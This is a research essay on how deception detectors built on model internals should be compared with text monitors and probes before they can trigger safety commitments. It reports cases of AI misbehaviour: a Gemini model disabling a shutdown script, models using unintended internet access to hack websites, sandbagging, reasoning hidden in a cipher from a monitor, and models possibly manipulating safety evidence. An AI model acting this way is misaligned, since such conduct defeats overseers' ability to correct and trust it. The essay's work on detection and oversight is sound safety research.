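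In *Downstream applications as validation of interpretability*, Marks writes that solving even a toy problem is evidence for an interpretability insight if nobody else can solve it. The biographies experiment no longer meets that standard, because it doesn't show SAEs doing anything that simple methods can't. His argument about missing data still holds, because word deletion requires someone to know about the misleading cue and list the words that carry it. A person who reads latents might notice a cue that nobody suspected, and some cues, such as a model's belief that it is being tested, have no list of words to delete.

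A harder test would be more informative. The LessWrong post suggests using SHIFT to improve Apollo Research's deception probe, and says that success at this would prove SAEs useful. It notes that later studies of similar methods got promising results on more complex datasets, but still in fairly artificial settings. Two years after the original experiment, *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models* (2026) still uses the biographies as a test and does not include word deletion among its six comparison methods.

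### Asking a language model to read the data

Discovery also has an obvious baseline, which is to ask a language model to describe patterns in the texts. Jiang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, found that SAEs did better. They passed texts through a "reader" model, Llama-3.3-70B, and recorded which latents were active in each text. To compare two AI models, they looked for latents that were active in more of one model's answers than the other's. This showed, for example, that Grok-4 clarifies ambiguous questions more often than nine other models do.

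The SAE method found larger differences between models than the language-model methods, which cost two to eight times as much. The researchers also hid ten texts with an odd pattern, such as Croatian with lots of emojis, among 990 ordinary ones. The SAE method found the patterns, while the language model found them only some of the time, depending on the order of the texts.

Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2026), in *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing*, ran a new comparison with an improved language-model method. A language model lists the differences between two models' answers to each of 1,000 real user prompts. A clustering algorithm groups similar differences, and the language model summarises each group as a hypothesis, such as "Model A gives shorter answers". Another step then tests the hypotheses on 500 new prompts, using two scores:

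frequency = share of prompts where either answer shows the behaviour

accuracy = share of those prompts where the predicted model shows it more

Jiang and colleagues used a single score, roughly frequency × (2 × accuracy − 1). A behaviour that appears on 10% of prompts and always identifies the right model (0.1 × 1) gets the same score of 0.1 as one that appears on every prompt but identifies the right model only 55% of the time (1 × 0.1), although a safety team would much rather know about the first.

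The methods performed about equally well on the two separate scores in three comparisons. One involved a model organism trained to give risky financial advice, and both methods found the harmful advice. Only the language-model method detected that the average answer had shrunk from 496 tokens to 68, and only the SAE method found a preference for aggressive growth strategies. The SAE's hypotheses also tended to describe small details. When a new version of a Gemini model used more tables, the SAE method reported an increase in vertical bars and hyphens.

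Neither method found the hidden behaviour of another organism, which assumed that its user was a woman. The researchers later found that the answers never stated this assumption and that few of the prompts could have revealed it. The SAE couldn't help because it was applied to the activations of a separate model that read the answers, not to the organism's own activations. Kempf and colleagues think that access to the organism's internals might have revealed the assumption. Their study therefore shows that an SAE is not clearly better than a language model at reading text, but leaves open whether reading a suspect model's own activations would reveal more.

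They did not measure cost, so SAEs may still be the better choice for very large collections of text. But a safety team should check which latents the SAE includes. The SAE in both studies came from Goodfire and has 65,536 latents, but Jiang and colleagues found descriptions for only 61,521. They suggest this may be because Goodfire removed many harmful features, which a search for dangerous behaviour would need most.

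A language model agent has also outperformed HypotheSAEs, the method behind the headline example. *Accelerating Social Science Research via Agentic Hypothesization and Experimentation* (2026) tested an agent that proposes hypotheses and writes code to check them. It predicted outcomes more accurately than HypotheSAEs and the other baselines in nine of ten settings. It could also test ideas that a latent computed from a single text cannot express, such as how a comment ranks against others in the same thread. All these tasks had recorded outcomes, so they are easier than looking for scheming.

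### Baselines that remain without labels

A developer with no labelled examples of scheming can still compare a detector with at least five cheaper methods:

- **Prompting.** Marks writes that in every study he knew of that classified statements as true or false, a well-tuned prompt would have been a very strong baseline. However, a model may confess to things it doesn't believe.
- **Search.** A semantic search of the training data, as in the auditing game, needs only a rough idea of what to look for.
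- **Reading transcripts.** A text monitor works only while the text is readable. In one of Marks's invented examples, a chatbot praises a joke while its reasoning, written in a simple cipher, calls the joke stale.
- **Clustering.** If SAEs are a kind of clustering, as Rajamanoharan suggests, Rumbelow's method of grouping similar activations is their closest competitor.
- **Probes trained on synthetic examples.** Apollo's deception probe is one example. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* recommends SAEs for open-ended discovery, but advises researchers to build a dataset once they have a clear target.

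Another simple option is to add random noise to a model's activations. Marks cites earlier work in which this appeared to expose deliberate underperformance, because a model that is underperforming on purpose may do better with noise added. The method needs access to the model's internals, but it doesn't need labels or an understanding of what the activations mean.

Of these methods, a probe trained on synthetic examples is the most direct rival to an SAE latent labelled "deception", though a developer can't measure how much real scheming either one misses. The lack of labels is a reason not to dismiss a detector for losing to a probe on another task, but it is no evidence that the detector works. Investigators who use a method for discovery can check its suggestions in other ways, such as by finding the suspicious documents or provoking the behaviour, but a detector that triggers a commitment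 by itself has to be right without those checks.

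## How should a detector be compared with a baseline?

In a fair comparison, researchers give the baseline the same data and care as the detector, and fix the rules before anyone sees the test results. They then measure how many more lies a developer would catch by adding the detector to its existing tools, for the same number of false alarms. A detector can do worse than a text monitor when the two are compared directly and still do well on this measure.

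### Giving the baseline a fair chance

Researchers who invent a method usually also choose and tune the baselines it is compared with. *Benchmarking Neural Network Training Algorithms* (2023) describes how they can unintentionally bias the comparison, for example by choosing settings that suit the new method without checking whether they suit the baseline. Less careful experiments take less work and tend to give more impressive results. *REFORMS* (2023), a set of reporting standards for science that uses machine learning, warns of the same problem when researchers use different procedures to select the baseline and the new method.

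Kantamneni and colleagues tried ten settings for every kind of probe, and they list equal effort on baselines among their main lessons. Matching the number of settings isn't always enough, because different methods involve different choices. An SAE detector requires choosing a layer, an SAE and a number of latents, while a prompted classifier requires choosing the wording and a model. If a team spends three weeks on the detector and an afternoon on the prompt, the result may mostly reflect that difference in effort.

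The detector and the baseline should also get the same labelled examples. A prompted classifier doesn't need them, but it can use them. If the detector learned from 1,000 labelled transcripts, the researchers can use the same 1,000 to choose between prompt wordings, or include a few in the prompt as examples.

The text monitor should also see everything the model saw. In *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, Gao (2026) tested whether probes could predict that an AI agent would obey a malicious instruction planted in the output of one of its tools. The text baseline received the whole visible history up to the moment the probe read the activations, and it combined word statistics with three forecasts from a larger language model.

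Gao also explains why a probe's advantage is always relative to a particular text monitor. If O is everything a fixed model has read and A is its activations, then A = f(O), because the model computes its activations from its input. An ideal reader of O could work out A and would gain nothing from seeing it. A probe that beats a text monitor has therefore beaten an imperfect reader, and a better reader might match the probe. If the monitor sees less text than the model did, the probe's advantage may come from the missing text. This could have happened in *Telling FIBS*, where the monitor couldn't read the instruction to sabotage.

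Sometimes a simple method is enough to explain a model's behaviour. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* describes how Gemini 2.5 Pro, while working through a list of maths problems, sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down before it finished. The DeepMind team read the model's reasoning and suspected that two conflicting instructions had confused it. When they told it that shutdown took priority, it always complied. Anyone who proposes a detector for resistance to shutdown should show that it provides information beyond what they could get by reading the reasoning and changing the prompt.

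Researchers should make all their choices on validation data and use the test set once. If a team tries 20 worthless versions of a detector on the test set, and each has an independent 5% chance of beating the baseline by luck, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. Researchers should also check that the test set contains no examples the detector was trained on. In a dataset for predicting when a model will refuse a request, Gao found that 207 of the 969 test requests also appeared in the official training set, though the results held up on the other 762.

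Validation data only helps in choosing a method if it resembles the test data. When Kantamneni and colleagues deliberately corrupted the training labels, they corrupted the validation labels too, so they compared two fixed methods instead of choosing methods by validation score. A developer looking for strategic deception has a similar problem because the lies in its validation data are staged. The developer would do better to name the detector and the baseline in advance than to trust whichever scores highest on those lies.

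### Many tasks, changed conditions and margins of error

Almost any method can look good on a single task. Kantamneni and colleagues suggest that this may explain Anthropic's favourable result for SAE probes, which came from one dataset. A study should therefore cover many tasks and report the results for all of them, including those where the new method did worse than the baseline.

For each task, researchers should run both methods on the same transcripts and report the difference with a confidence interval. A common way to get the interval is the bootstrap. Researchers draw transcripts at random from the test set, allowing repeats, to form a new set of the same size. They compute the difference between the methods on this set, repeat this thousands of times, and report the range that contains the middle 95% of the differences. If a set contains many hard transcripts, both methods do worse,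 and the difference changes less than either score. Gao drew 5,000 such sets and kept related examples together, because ten attempts at the same task are not independent.

These intervals can change the conclusion. When Gao set the thresholds for at most 5% false alarms, adding a probe to a text baseline raised the share of high-stakes inputs caught from 38% to 64%. The interval for this gain ran from 15 to 43 percentage points. With thresholds set for 10%, the gain was 8 points and the interval ran from −2 to 22. The evidence that the probe helped is therefore good at the strict threshold but not at the looser one.

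Comparisons with a null control need a margin of error as well. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) recommends applying the method to many randomised networks. If T is the method's score on the real network and B is the number of randomised ones, then

p = (1 + number of randomised networks that score at least T) / (1 + B)

With a single randomised network, the p-value can't fall below 0.5, however badly that network does. With 99, it can fall to 0.01, which is much stronger evidence that the result isn't due to chance.

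Researchers should then repeat the comparison under changed conditions, such as another language, another kind of lie or a new version of the model. *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (2026) moved probes from one language model to another. On the BeaverTails dataset, the share of harmful content caught at a 10% false-positive rate fell from 82% to 55%. Calibrating the transfer raised it only to about 64%. The loss was less visible in the AUROC, so a developer who checked only the AUROC after an update could have missed how much worse the detector had become.

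### Why AUROC can mislead when lies are rare

A detector can have a high AUROC and still catch no lies at a strict threshold, as in an invented example in the first section. False-positive rates below 1% contribute at most 0.01 to the AUROC, but when lies are rare, a developer may be able to tolerate only rates that low.

Gao's test of planted instructions comes close to this extreme. One version of the probe had an AUROC of 0.92 over individual attempts, but at a threshold set for 5% false alarms, it caught none of the 38 tasks in which the agent obeyed the malicious instruction at least once.

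AUROC and performance at a strict threshold can move in opposite directions. When Gao retrained the refusal detector to concentrate on low false-positive rates, its AUROC fell from 0.934 to 0.918. But with the threshold set for a 10% false-positive rate, it caught 81% of refusals, up from 78%, and produced fewer false positives. The result was exploratory, and a similar attempt aimed at a 5% rate made the detector worse.

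Some researchers prefer average precision, which is the share of alarms that are correct, averaged over different thresholds. In an example from *Metrics reloaded* (2022), a guide to evaluating medical image analysis, a classifier for a rare class has an AUROC of 0.95 but an average precision of 0.32.

Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024), in *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*, argue that AUROC is not misleading, because it measures how well a model ranks cases regardless of how rare the positives are. But they say no AUROC is high enough to prove a model useful, since it doesn't account for how harmful different errors are. *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance* (2024) also defends AUROC, and recommends measuring the share of positives caught directly when that is what matters. AUROC summarizes ranking reasonably well, but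 a developer setting up an alarm should follow this advice and decide by the number of lies caught at the false-positive rate it intends to use.

### Fixing the false-positive rate in advance

To set that rate honestly, researchers need a third set of data, made up of honest transcripts that they used neither for training nor for the final test. The strictest threshold they can set from it is the highest score among those transcripts. If there are m independent transcripts, the chance that more than a share α of future honest ones will exceed this threshold is at most (1 − α)^m. To keep that chance below 5%, they need

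m ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − α)

This gives 59 transcripts for a false-positive rate of 5% and 299 for 1%. The invented clause in the first section, which allowed one false alarm in 100,000 honest replies, would need about 300,000. One of Gao's tests, on an agent that used a web browser, had only 23 independent honest cases. The probe's AUROC was 0.87, but 23 cases were too few to certify a threshold even for a 10% false-positive rate, so Gao reported no detection rate.

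Even when a threshold is set with enough data, the false-alarm rate may not hold on new tasks. In the test of planted instructions, the thresholds for the main probe and for its combination with the text baseline were meant to keep false alarms below 10%, but the two detectors raised false alarms on 19% and 20% of the test tasks with harmless attempts. Chance alone would rarely produce such a gap, so the test tasks probably differed from those used to set the thresholds.

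Researchers also have to say whether they are counting false alarms per step or per task. If a detector scores ten steps of each honest task, and each step has an independent 5% chance of a false alarm, about 40% of honest tasks (1 − 0.95¹⁰) will set it off at least once. A comparison should use the per-task rate if a person has to review the whole task after an alarm.

Van Calster and colleagues would object to choosing a false-positive rate first, because they think the threshold should depend on how much harm each kind of error does. For women with an ovarian tumour, surgeons often recommend the more extensive operation when the probability of cancer is at least 10%, which means accepting up to nine unnecessary extensive operations for each cancer treated properly. A fixed false-positive rate can't be justified this way, because the acceptable rate also depends on how common cancer is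 and how many cases the test finds.

This argument is strong when doctors know how common a disease is. But nobody knows how often a given model deceives its developer, so the developer can't reliably convert a detector's score into a probability of deception. The developer can measure false alarms on honest transcripts, and it knows how many alarms its staff can investigate. A fixed false-alarm rate is therefore more practical for now, though the developer should still consider the consequences of false alarms and missed deception when choosing it.

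### Is a linear probe interpretability or a baseline?

*linear vs non linear probes for interpretability* describes a case in which probes helped people understand a network. Researchers had trained a network to predict legal moves in the board game Othello and wanted to know whether its activations represented the board. Linear probes failed when trained to classify each square as black, white or empty. They worked when Neel Nanda had them classify pieces by whether they belonged to the player about to move, which is closer to how the network represents the board. Their success revealed something about that representation that the network's moves alone did not.

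The DeepMind team also treats probes as part of its expertise. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* lists probe-based monitors that need little compute among the benefits of working with a model's internals, though the team doesn't think it matters whether such work counts as mechanistic interpretability. Marks, by contrast, considers a probe used only as a classifier to be ordinary machine learning.

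For a safety commitment, a probe can be either the proposed alarm or the baseline. A probe proposed as the alarm should have to improve on text monitors, while an SAE or other complex method should have to improve on a probe.

The choice of baseline affects what a result shows. If a linear probe beats every available text monitor, access to the activations was useful, but the result doesn't show that understanding them was. If an SAE loses to a linear probe, that counts against the SAE, not against reading activations.

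### What a losing detector can add

Medical statisticians have faced a similar problem with new blood tests, which doctors use alongside a patient's age, symptoms and earlier results. Vickers, Cronin and Begg (2011), in *One statistical test is sufficient for assessing new predictive markers*, compare predictions from the existing information with predictions from the existing information plus the new test. How well the new test does alone is a different question. For a deception detector, the added value is

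lies caught by baselines and detector together − lies caught by baselines alone

where both have the same false-alarm budget. A gain is possible only if the detector says something about the truth once the baseline's score is known. Among transcripts with the same monitor score, the deceptive ones should tend to have different detector scores from the honest ones. If they don't, no way of combining the two scores will help.

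Suppose a developer has 10,000 transcripts, of which 100 are deceptive. The text monitor catches 80 of these and the detector catches 60. Each also wrongly flags 99 of the 9,900 honest transcripts, or 1%. The detector's 60 include 15 that the monitor missed.

| Alarm | Lies caught | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Text monitor | 80 | 99 |
| Detector | 60 | 99 |
| Either one | 95 | At most 198 |
| Text monitor with a looser threshold | 84 | 198 |

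The detector alone catches 20 fewer than the monitor alone, but together they catch 95. Part of the improvement over the monitor alone comes from allowing more false alarms. If the monitor's threshold were loosened until it also produced 198 false alarms, it would catch 84 by itself, so the detector adds 11 catches.

The detector provides information that the monitor's verdict doesn't. It flags 15 of the 20 lies that the monitor missed (75%), but at most 99 of the 9,801 honest transcripts that the monitor passed (about 1%).

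Now suppose that all 60 of the detector's catches are among the monitor's 80. Each method's own totals are unchanged, but sounding the alarm whenever either one flags a transcript still catches only 80 lies, with up to 198 false alarms. A developer would catch more, 84, by loosening the monitor and not using the detector. The head-to-head score is 80 to 60 in both cases, so a developer can't use it to decide whether to keep the detector.

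Even this second detector might be useful for a different purpose. If none of its false alarms coincide with the monitor's, then an alarm that requires both to flag a transcript catches 60 lies with no false alarms in this sample. A developer might want such an alarm before taking an expensive step such as withdrawing a model. Researchers should therefore run the detector on the transcripts that the monitor flagged, as well as those it passed.

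Fanshawe, Nicholson and colleagues (2024), in *A review of methods for the analysis of diagnostic tests*, explain how such combinations depend on the overlap between two tests. An alarm that needs only one flag works best when the tests miss different cases but make the same false alarms. In the first example, if both methods raised the same 99 false alarms, the pair would catch 95 lies without raising any more, and the added value would be 15. Researchers can't work out the overlap from separate studies of each test. If they assumed the two methods miss lies independently, they would expect the pair to catch 100 × (1 − 0.2 × 0.4) = 92 lies, which is too low for the first detector and much too high for the second.

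In Gao's test of planted instructions, adding a probe to a text baseline produced no extra catches. With thresholds set for 10% false alarms, the baseline alone caught 22 of the 38 tasks in which the agent had obeyed the planted instructions. Combining it with the probe's score caught the same 22, with the same rate of false alarms.

A gain of 11 catches out of 100 is also uncertain. If the four extra lies that the loosened monitor catches are all among the five that the pair misses, an approximate 95% confidence interval for the gain runs from 3 to 19. Relying instead on whether the AUROC improves significantly would be a mistake, because that test can miss a real contribution. Vickers and colleagues simulated studies of 500 patients in which both the old and the new marker were modestly useful. When the markers were independent, a standard regression test detected the new marker's contribution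 in about 90% of the studies, while comparing AUROCs detected it in 36%.

Cook (2018) points out in *Quantifying the added value of new biomarkers* that a statistically detectable contribution may still be too small to matter. Cook also warns that some popular measures of added value can show an improvement from a useless marker, especially when the predicted probabilities are inaccurate. Counting catches at a stated false-alarm limit is easier to interpret, and it shows how many false alarms come with each extra catch. In the first example, adding the detector to the original monitor gives 15 more catches for at most 99 more false alarms, or 6.6 per extra catch. Loosening the monitor's threshold instead adds about 25 false alarms per extra catch. A developer willing to investigate nine false alarms to find one lie should therefore add the detector rather than loosen the threshold.

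A detector's added value depends on the baseline, so it can disappear when the baseline improves. *Methods for Evaluation of medical prediction Models, Tests And Biomarkers* includes a study of D-dimer, a blood test for clots. The test's estimated added value depended on whether the researchers used the existing prediction model as it was or refitted it first. A developer should likewise retune its text monitor before measuring what a detector adds, and measure again when a better monitor becomes available. It should also try adding a second text monitor instead of the detector, since two monitors with different prompts may also miss different lies.

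### When the test stops tracking the goal

All these comparisons use what the DeepMind team calls a proxy task, a measurable task that stands in for the real goal. Proxy tasks are subject to Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure becomes less reliable once people optimise for it. The team's example is a lie detector that catches only explicit admissions, such as "I should lie now". It could score perfectly on a benchmark full of such admissions and still miss strategic deception.

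The team spent much of 2024 trying to make SAEs reconstruct activations more accurately for a given number of active latents, and later concluded that it had learned far more from practical tasks. *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* likewise questions whether reconstruction error is a good guide to the tasks people care about. Probing is a more practical test, but Kantamneni and colleagues call it a proxy too.

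*The pragmatic interpretability trap* argues that measuring progress by such tasks will crowd out attempts to understand models. That is a reasonable worry about how researchers spend their time, but a weaker objection to testing a detector, since a developer needs the detector to catch lies whether or not anyone understands how it works. Understanding would still help predict which lies the detector will miss, and a benchmark can't do that for lies unlike those it contains.

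*A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* advises researchers to keep asking how a method could succeed on the proxy but fail at the real goal, and to test on different data. An outside group could make this routine by building new kinds of deceptive transcripts and keeping them secret until the detector and the baselines are final. If the detectors that add the most on the public benchmark add little on the secret one, developers have probably been fitting their detectors to the public benchmark. The outside group would then need to build another set, because developers could also fit their detectors to the one they had just seen.

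## Should a detector have to beat baselines before it can trigger a commitment?

A detector should have to beat randomised copies of itself and catch something that the developer's simpler monitors miss, but it shouldn't have to outscore every one of those monitors. The question is still mostly hypothetical, because developers' published commitments depend mainly on what a model can do and very little on what anyone finds inside it.

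### What developers have promised

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (July 2026 version, still listed as current on 2 December) includes a threshold for misaligned AI systems in high-stakes settings. A model crosses it when people rely on the model heavily, it has extensive access to sensitive assets, and it is capable enough of independent work and subterfuge that it could plausibly carry out sabotage that makes a later catastrophe much more likely. The threshold doesn't require a finding that the model has bad aims. Once a model crosses it, the developer should argue convincingly that the model won't carry out such sabotage. Anthropic expects early versions of this argument to rely heavily on what the model can't do, and later ones to include evidence that it isn't inclined to deceive. Anthropic recommends this to the whole industry and expects to do it too, but doesn't guarantee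 that it will.

Anthropic plans regular alignment assessments "meaningfully incorporating mechanistic interpretability" once AI reaches another threshold, where it could replace all of the company's researchers and engineers or double the pace of AI progress. But the company names no internal finding that would oblige it to act, and it says it can't yet specify which evaluations will decide whether a model has crossed a threshold. Anthropic does promise to delay development in one situation, when it has or will soon have a model above this threshold and has clear evidence that no competitor is close. The promise lapses once Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead.

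OpenAI and Google DeepMind also first based their commitments on capabilities. According to Karnofsky's primer for the Carnegie Endowment, the OpenAI framework in force in mid-2024 barred the company from releasing a model whose risk remained "high" after safeguards, and from developing it further if the risk remained "critical". Google DeepMind's framework at the time had "critical capability levels", and the company would pause deployment or development if safeguards weren't ready. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (December 2026) lists fixed evaluations, monitoring during training and deployment, and adversarial auditing. None of its headings mentions interpretability, though auditors may use it.

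A badly designed trigger in one of these frameworks could spread to other companies and into law. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, 11 other companies have followed Anthropic's example, and the frameworks have served as a basis for laws in California, New York and the European Union.

### What the evidence in risk reports looks like

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), which covers its models as of July, defines a computation inside a model as misaligned if it could affect the output and a reasonable person who fully understood it would object to it (quoted in Mowshowitz, *Anthropic Risk Report*). Anthropic adds that full understanding might require interpretability tools that don't exist yet.

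Without such tools, much of the argument concerns behaviour. *Making sense of the misalignment risk model* identifies the central claim as "models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities", meaning they probably can't undermine oversight without leaving signs. Many later claims depend on this one. For example, the fact that nobody has observed severe misalignment is good evidence that there is little of it only if models can't hide it. Anthropic lists the possibility that it has underestimated covert capabilities among the report's limitations.

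METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models for dangerous abilities, reviewed this argument in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the risk was probably low, but mainly because of the models' limited capabilities rather than Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Their review was fairly light and used only the internal version of the report. If they are right, a reliable internal detector would be very useful, because as models improve, limited capability will stop being a reason to think the risk is low.

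Anthropic compares some of its internal findings with simpler methods. Its system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5 included steering with random latents as a null control. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes a newer method that the company used in pre-release audits of Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview. One copy of the model learns to turn an activation vector into a passage of English, and another learns to rebuild the vector from the passage alone. Training rewards passages that allow an accurate reconstruction.

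To test the method, the researchers used a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 with a single hidden motive behind dozens of odd habits, such as adding chocolate to every recipe. They withheld the training data that had taught it the motive, so auditors couldn't find the motive with a semantic search, which had been possible in the earlier auditing game. Auditors with the new method found the motive 12% to 15% of the time. Without it, they succeeded less than 3% of the time, even with other interpretability tools. This is the right comparison to make because it measures what the method adds to auditors' existing tools.

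Another result needs a stronger baseline. The passages suggested that Claude suspected a test in 16% of runs of an evaluation for destructive actions, although it never wrote that it did. The figure was 26% on a popular coding benchmark and below 1% in ordinary conversations. The method therefore improves on reading what Claude writes about being tested. But benchmark problems look different from ordinary conversations, so a language model given only the text might produce similar percentages by picking out the tasks that look artificial. The researchers could check this by giving such a model the same transcripts.

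### A research norm and a control group

In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Google DeepMind's interpretability team recommends "method minimalism", which means trying prompting, steering, probing and reading the model's reasoning first, and developing something more complicated only if these fail. The team admits to a bias towards fancy techniques, and advises trying simple methods even on problems that researchers chose because they expected only interpretability to work.

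Method minimalism is a rule about how researchers spend their time, so it doesn't settle what should trigger a commitment. The team considers baselines crucial when researchers claim to have a better method, and less important when they claim to have understood something. A developer that proposes a detector as an alarm is making a claim about a method, so the stricter standard applies. The team would still welcome a very complex method that demonstrably worked. It no longer believes that methods that read a model's internals are inherently more rigorous than other methods, and thinks rigour comes partly from combining several sources of evidence. A detector that ranks second could still be one of those sources.

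Karnofsky's ideal test for a capability trigger also includes a baseline. Novices try to make a weapon with or without the model's help, and both groups have the same equipment, search engines and textbooks. Karnofsky asks whether the group with the model succeeds reasonably often and whether it outperforms the control group. If it doesn't outperform the control group, the model has added nothing to what anyone could already find.

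To test a detector, investigators who have it can be compared with a control group who have every other tool, as in AuditBench and the chocolate experiment. The investigators with the detector should succeed more often than the control group, and often enough to be useful. A detector can meet this standard without being the best tool in the investigation. Similarly, in Karnofsky's experiment, a model that turns novices into competent weapon-makers is dangerous even though a human weapons expert would probably be a better adviser.

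Karnofsky suggests replacing this dangerous experiment with substitutes such as comparable laboratory work on a harmless pathogen. Model organisms are the substitute for real scheming models, but a weaker one. Work on a harmless pathogen can require much the same laboratory skills as work on a dangerous one, whereas nobody knows how closely a model trained to lie resembles one that began lying on its own.

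### Why a commitment needs the comparison

False alarms can be very disruptive. In late November 2026, Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models so that its safety and security measures could keep up (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). Anthropic chose when to pause, but a detector could force a pause at any time. Suppose a developer checks every week whether the conditions for a pause are met, and each check has an independent 1% chance of a false alarm. The chance of at least one needless pause in a year is 1 − 0.99⁵², or about 41%.

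A developer can also refuse to act on evidence that experts dispute. Cotra (2026) writes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that there are no settled methods for measuring whether AI systems might try to undermine human control, and that companies don't make standardised claims about risk that others could verify. People disagree even about capabilities. The reviewers in METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) had extensive private data and agreed that the risk was low, but still thought it plausible that the models had crossed an early-warning threshold.

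Mowshowitz expects a developer whose model crosses a threshold in a seemingly harmless way to change the threshold or find some other way to ignore it. If critics can show that a word counter does as well as the detector, the developer has a respectable reason to ignore the alarm. Agreeing on the comparison in advance removes that reason, though the developer may still want to ignore the alarm. The requirement can also create new disputes, because a developer that dislikes an alarm could keep proposing new baselines until the detector loses to one, so the list of baselines has to be final before the test begins.

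If a simpler method works as well as the detector, the commitment can name that method instead. The best argument for including text monitors among the baselines seems to be that a commitment works better when people who aren't specialists can see why it took effect. A board member or a judge can read the sentence that a text monitor flagged, but has no similar way to check a probe's score of 0.97.

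### Beating a null control

The weakest version of the requirement could read:

> A detector may trigger this commitment only if it catches at least twice as many deceptive tasks as the best of 99 randomised copies of itself, at the same false-alarm rate.

For a probe, the baseline copies would be trained on labels shuffled separately within fiction, role-play and ordinary work. For an SAE probe, the copies would use an SAE whose encoder stays at its random starting values. A method that translates activations into English has no labels to shuffle, but researchers can give it activations from the wrong transcript. If it mentions deception as often as it does with the right ones, those mentions don't come from the activations.

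Training 99 probes takes little compute, but training 99 large SAEs could cost more than the detector is worth. Using 19 copies instead of 99 raises the lowest possible p-value from 0.01 to 0.05, which may be an acceptable compromise.

There is hardly any reason to let a detector trigger a commitment if it can't beat simple baselines, but beating them proves little. At a false-alarm rate of 1%, a probe that has learned nothing catches about 1% of deceptive tasks. The best of 99 such probes might catch 3%, so a detector that caught 6% would pass while missing 94% of deceptive tasks. A detector could also pass even if it caught only deception that a text monitor would catch more cheaply.

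The commitment therefore needs a separate limit on errors, which the developer can derive from its own circumstances. If its staff can investigate 20 alarms a week and the model performs 10,000 honest tasks a week, the developer can tolerate a false-alarm rate of 0.2%. It could then require a detector to catch at least half of the deceptive tasks in the test at that rate. This requirement doesn't depend on how the methods rank, so detectors that catch 70% and 75% would both pass, while one that catches 8% would fail even if it were the best available.

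### Adding value to the baselines

The second version takes into account what the developer already has:

> Adding the detector to the developer's other monitors must catch at least 5 more of every 100 deceptive tasks, at no more than 1 false alarm per 1,000 honest tasks. The 95% confidence interval for this gain must lie above zero. The other monitors must include a linear probe and a language model that reads everything the model read and wrote.

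A detector can satisfy this clause even if it catches fewer lies than the text monitor, as the worked example of added value showed. Because the baselines include a linear probe, an SAE detector has to add something beyond what this simpler method finds in the same activations.

The test is demanding but feasible. Suppose that, out of every 100 deceptive tasks, the combination catches 8 that the other monitors miss and misses 3 that they catch. The net gain is 5 in 100, and its approximate confidence interval excludes zero once the test contains about 170 deceptive tasks. Certifying the false-alarm limit takes about 3,000 honest tasks. Any developer whose model does ordinary office work can supply the honest tasks, but trustworthy deceptive tasks are much harder to get.

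The developer has to make the other monitors as good as it reasonably can, and it has to use them. Mowshowitz points out that in one of Anthropic's evaluations, models had unintended access to the internet 141,006 times and hacked real websites in three incidents, and that the company noticed only in a later review. Even a monitor that works in tests provides no protection if nobody runs it on such evaluations. And if the developer compares the detector with a poorly prompted monitor, the detector may get credit for catches that a better prompt would have made.

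Independent methods can also confirm each other, and the clause should give credit for this. Suppose 1 task in 1,000 is deceptive, a text monitor catches 80% of these and a detector 60%, and each wrongly flags 1% of honest tasks. About 6% of the tasks the detector flags are deceptive. If both methods flag a task and their errors are independent, the probability of deception is about 83%. But if both wrongly flag the same honest tasks, for instance because both react to fiction, the probability stays at 6% or less. A developer that wants confirmation before it withdraws a model should therefore check whether the two methods make the same mistakes. The clause could accept either more catches or fewer false alarms for the same number of catches.

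Anthropic already treats its translated activations this way. The method sometimes invents details that aren't in the transcript, so the researchers look for recurring themes and try to confirm them by other means before fully trusting them. It also takes too much compute to run on every token of a long transcript. It adds value in an audit, where it raised the success rate from under 3% to at least 12%, but it would make a poor alarm because it still failed in at least 85% of attempts. A clause requiring added value therefore can't replace the limit on errors.

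The hardest objection to answer is that a text monitor may work well now but fail later against a model that keeps its aims out of its text. A probe that adds nothing today could then be the only detector that works. Anthropic warns that models able to automate AI research might be able to manipulate evidence about their own safety. Training may also make text less informative. Mowshowitz's commentary on the risk report criticises Anthropic for often exposing models' written reasoning to grading pressure, which could teach a model to write reasoning that looks good to the grader.

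This objection doesn't justify exempting detectors from the comparison, since a detector might fail against such a model too. A better response is to add a second test:

The reviewer will repeat the comparison on tasks where the model's text reveals nothing. A detector that adds value only on these tasks will stay in use, and the developer will have to investigate its alarms but won't have to withdraw the model.

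Researchers could build such tasks from model organisms that deny having a hidden goal, by comparing a false denial with the same words from a model that has no hidden goal. But they would still be testing the detector on models that someone trained to lie, which is a good reason to limit what the detector can trigger.

Investigating before withdrawing a model resembles the safety buffer in Karnofsky's primer, where a commitment takes effect when tests suggest that a dangerous capability is near, before it is clearly present. An internal alarm could start a low-effort search for evidence in the model's behaviour. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* supports this order. The DeepMind team says that showing a vector makes a model blackmail more often is better evidence than finding a latent that seems, from the passages that activate it, to represent awareness of testing.

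### Beating every baseline

The strictest version is the easiest to state:

> A detector may trigger this commitment only if it catches more deceptive tasks than every other method on the reviewer's list, at the same false-alarm rate.

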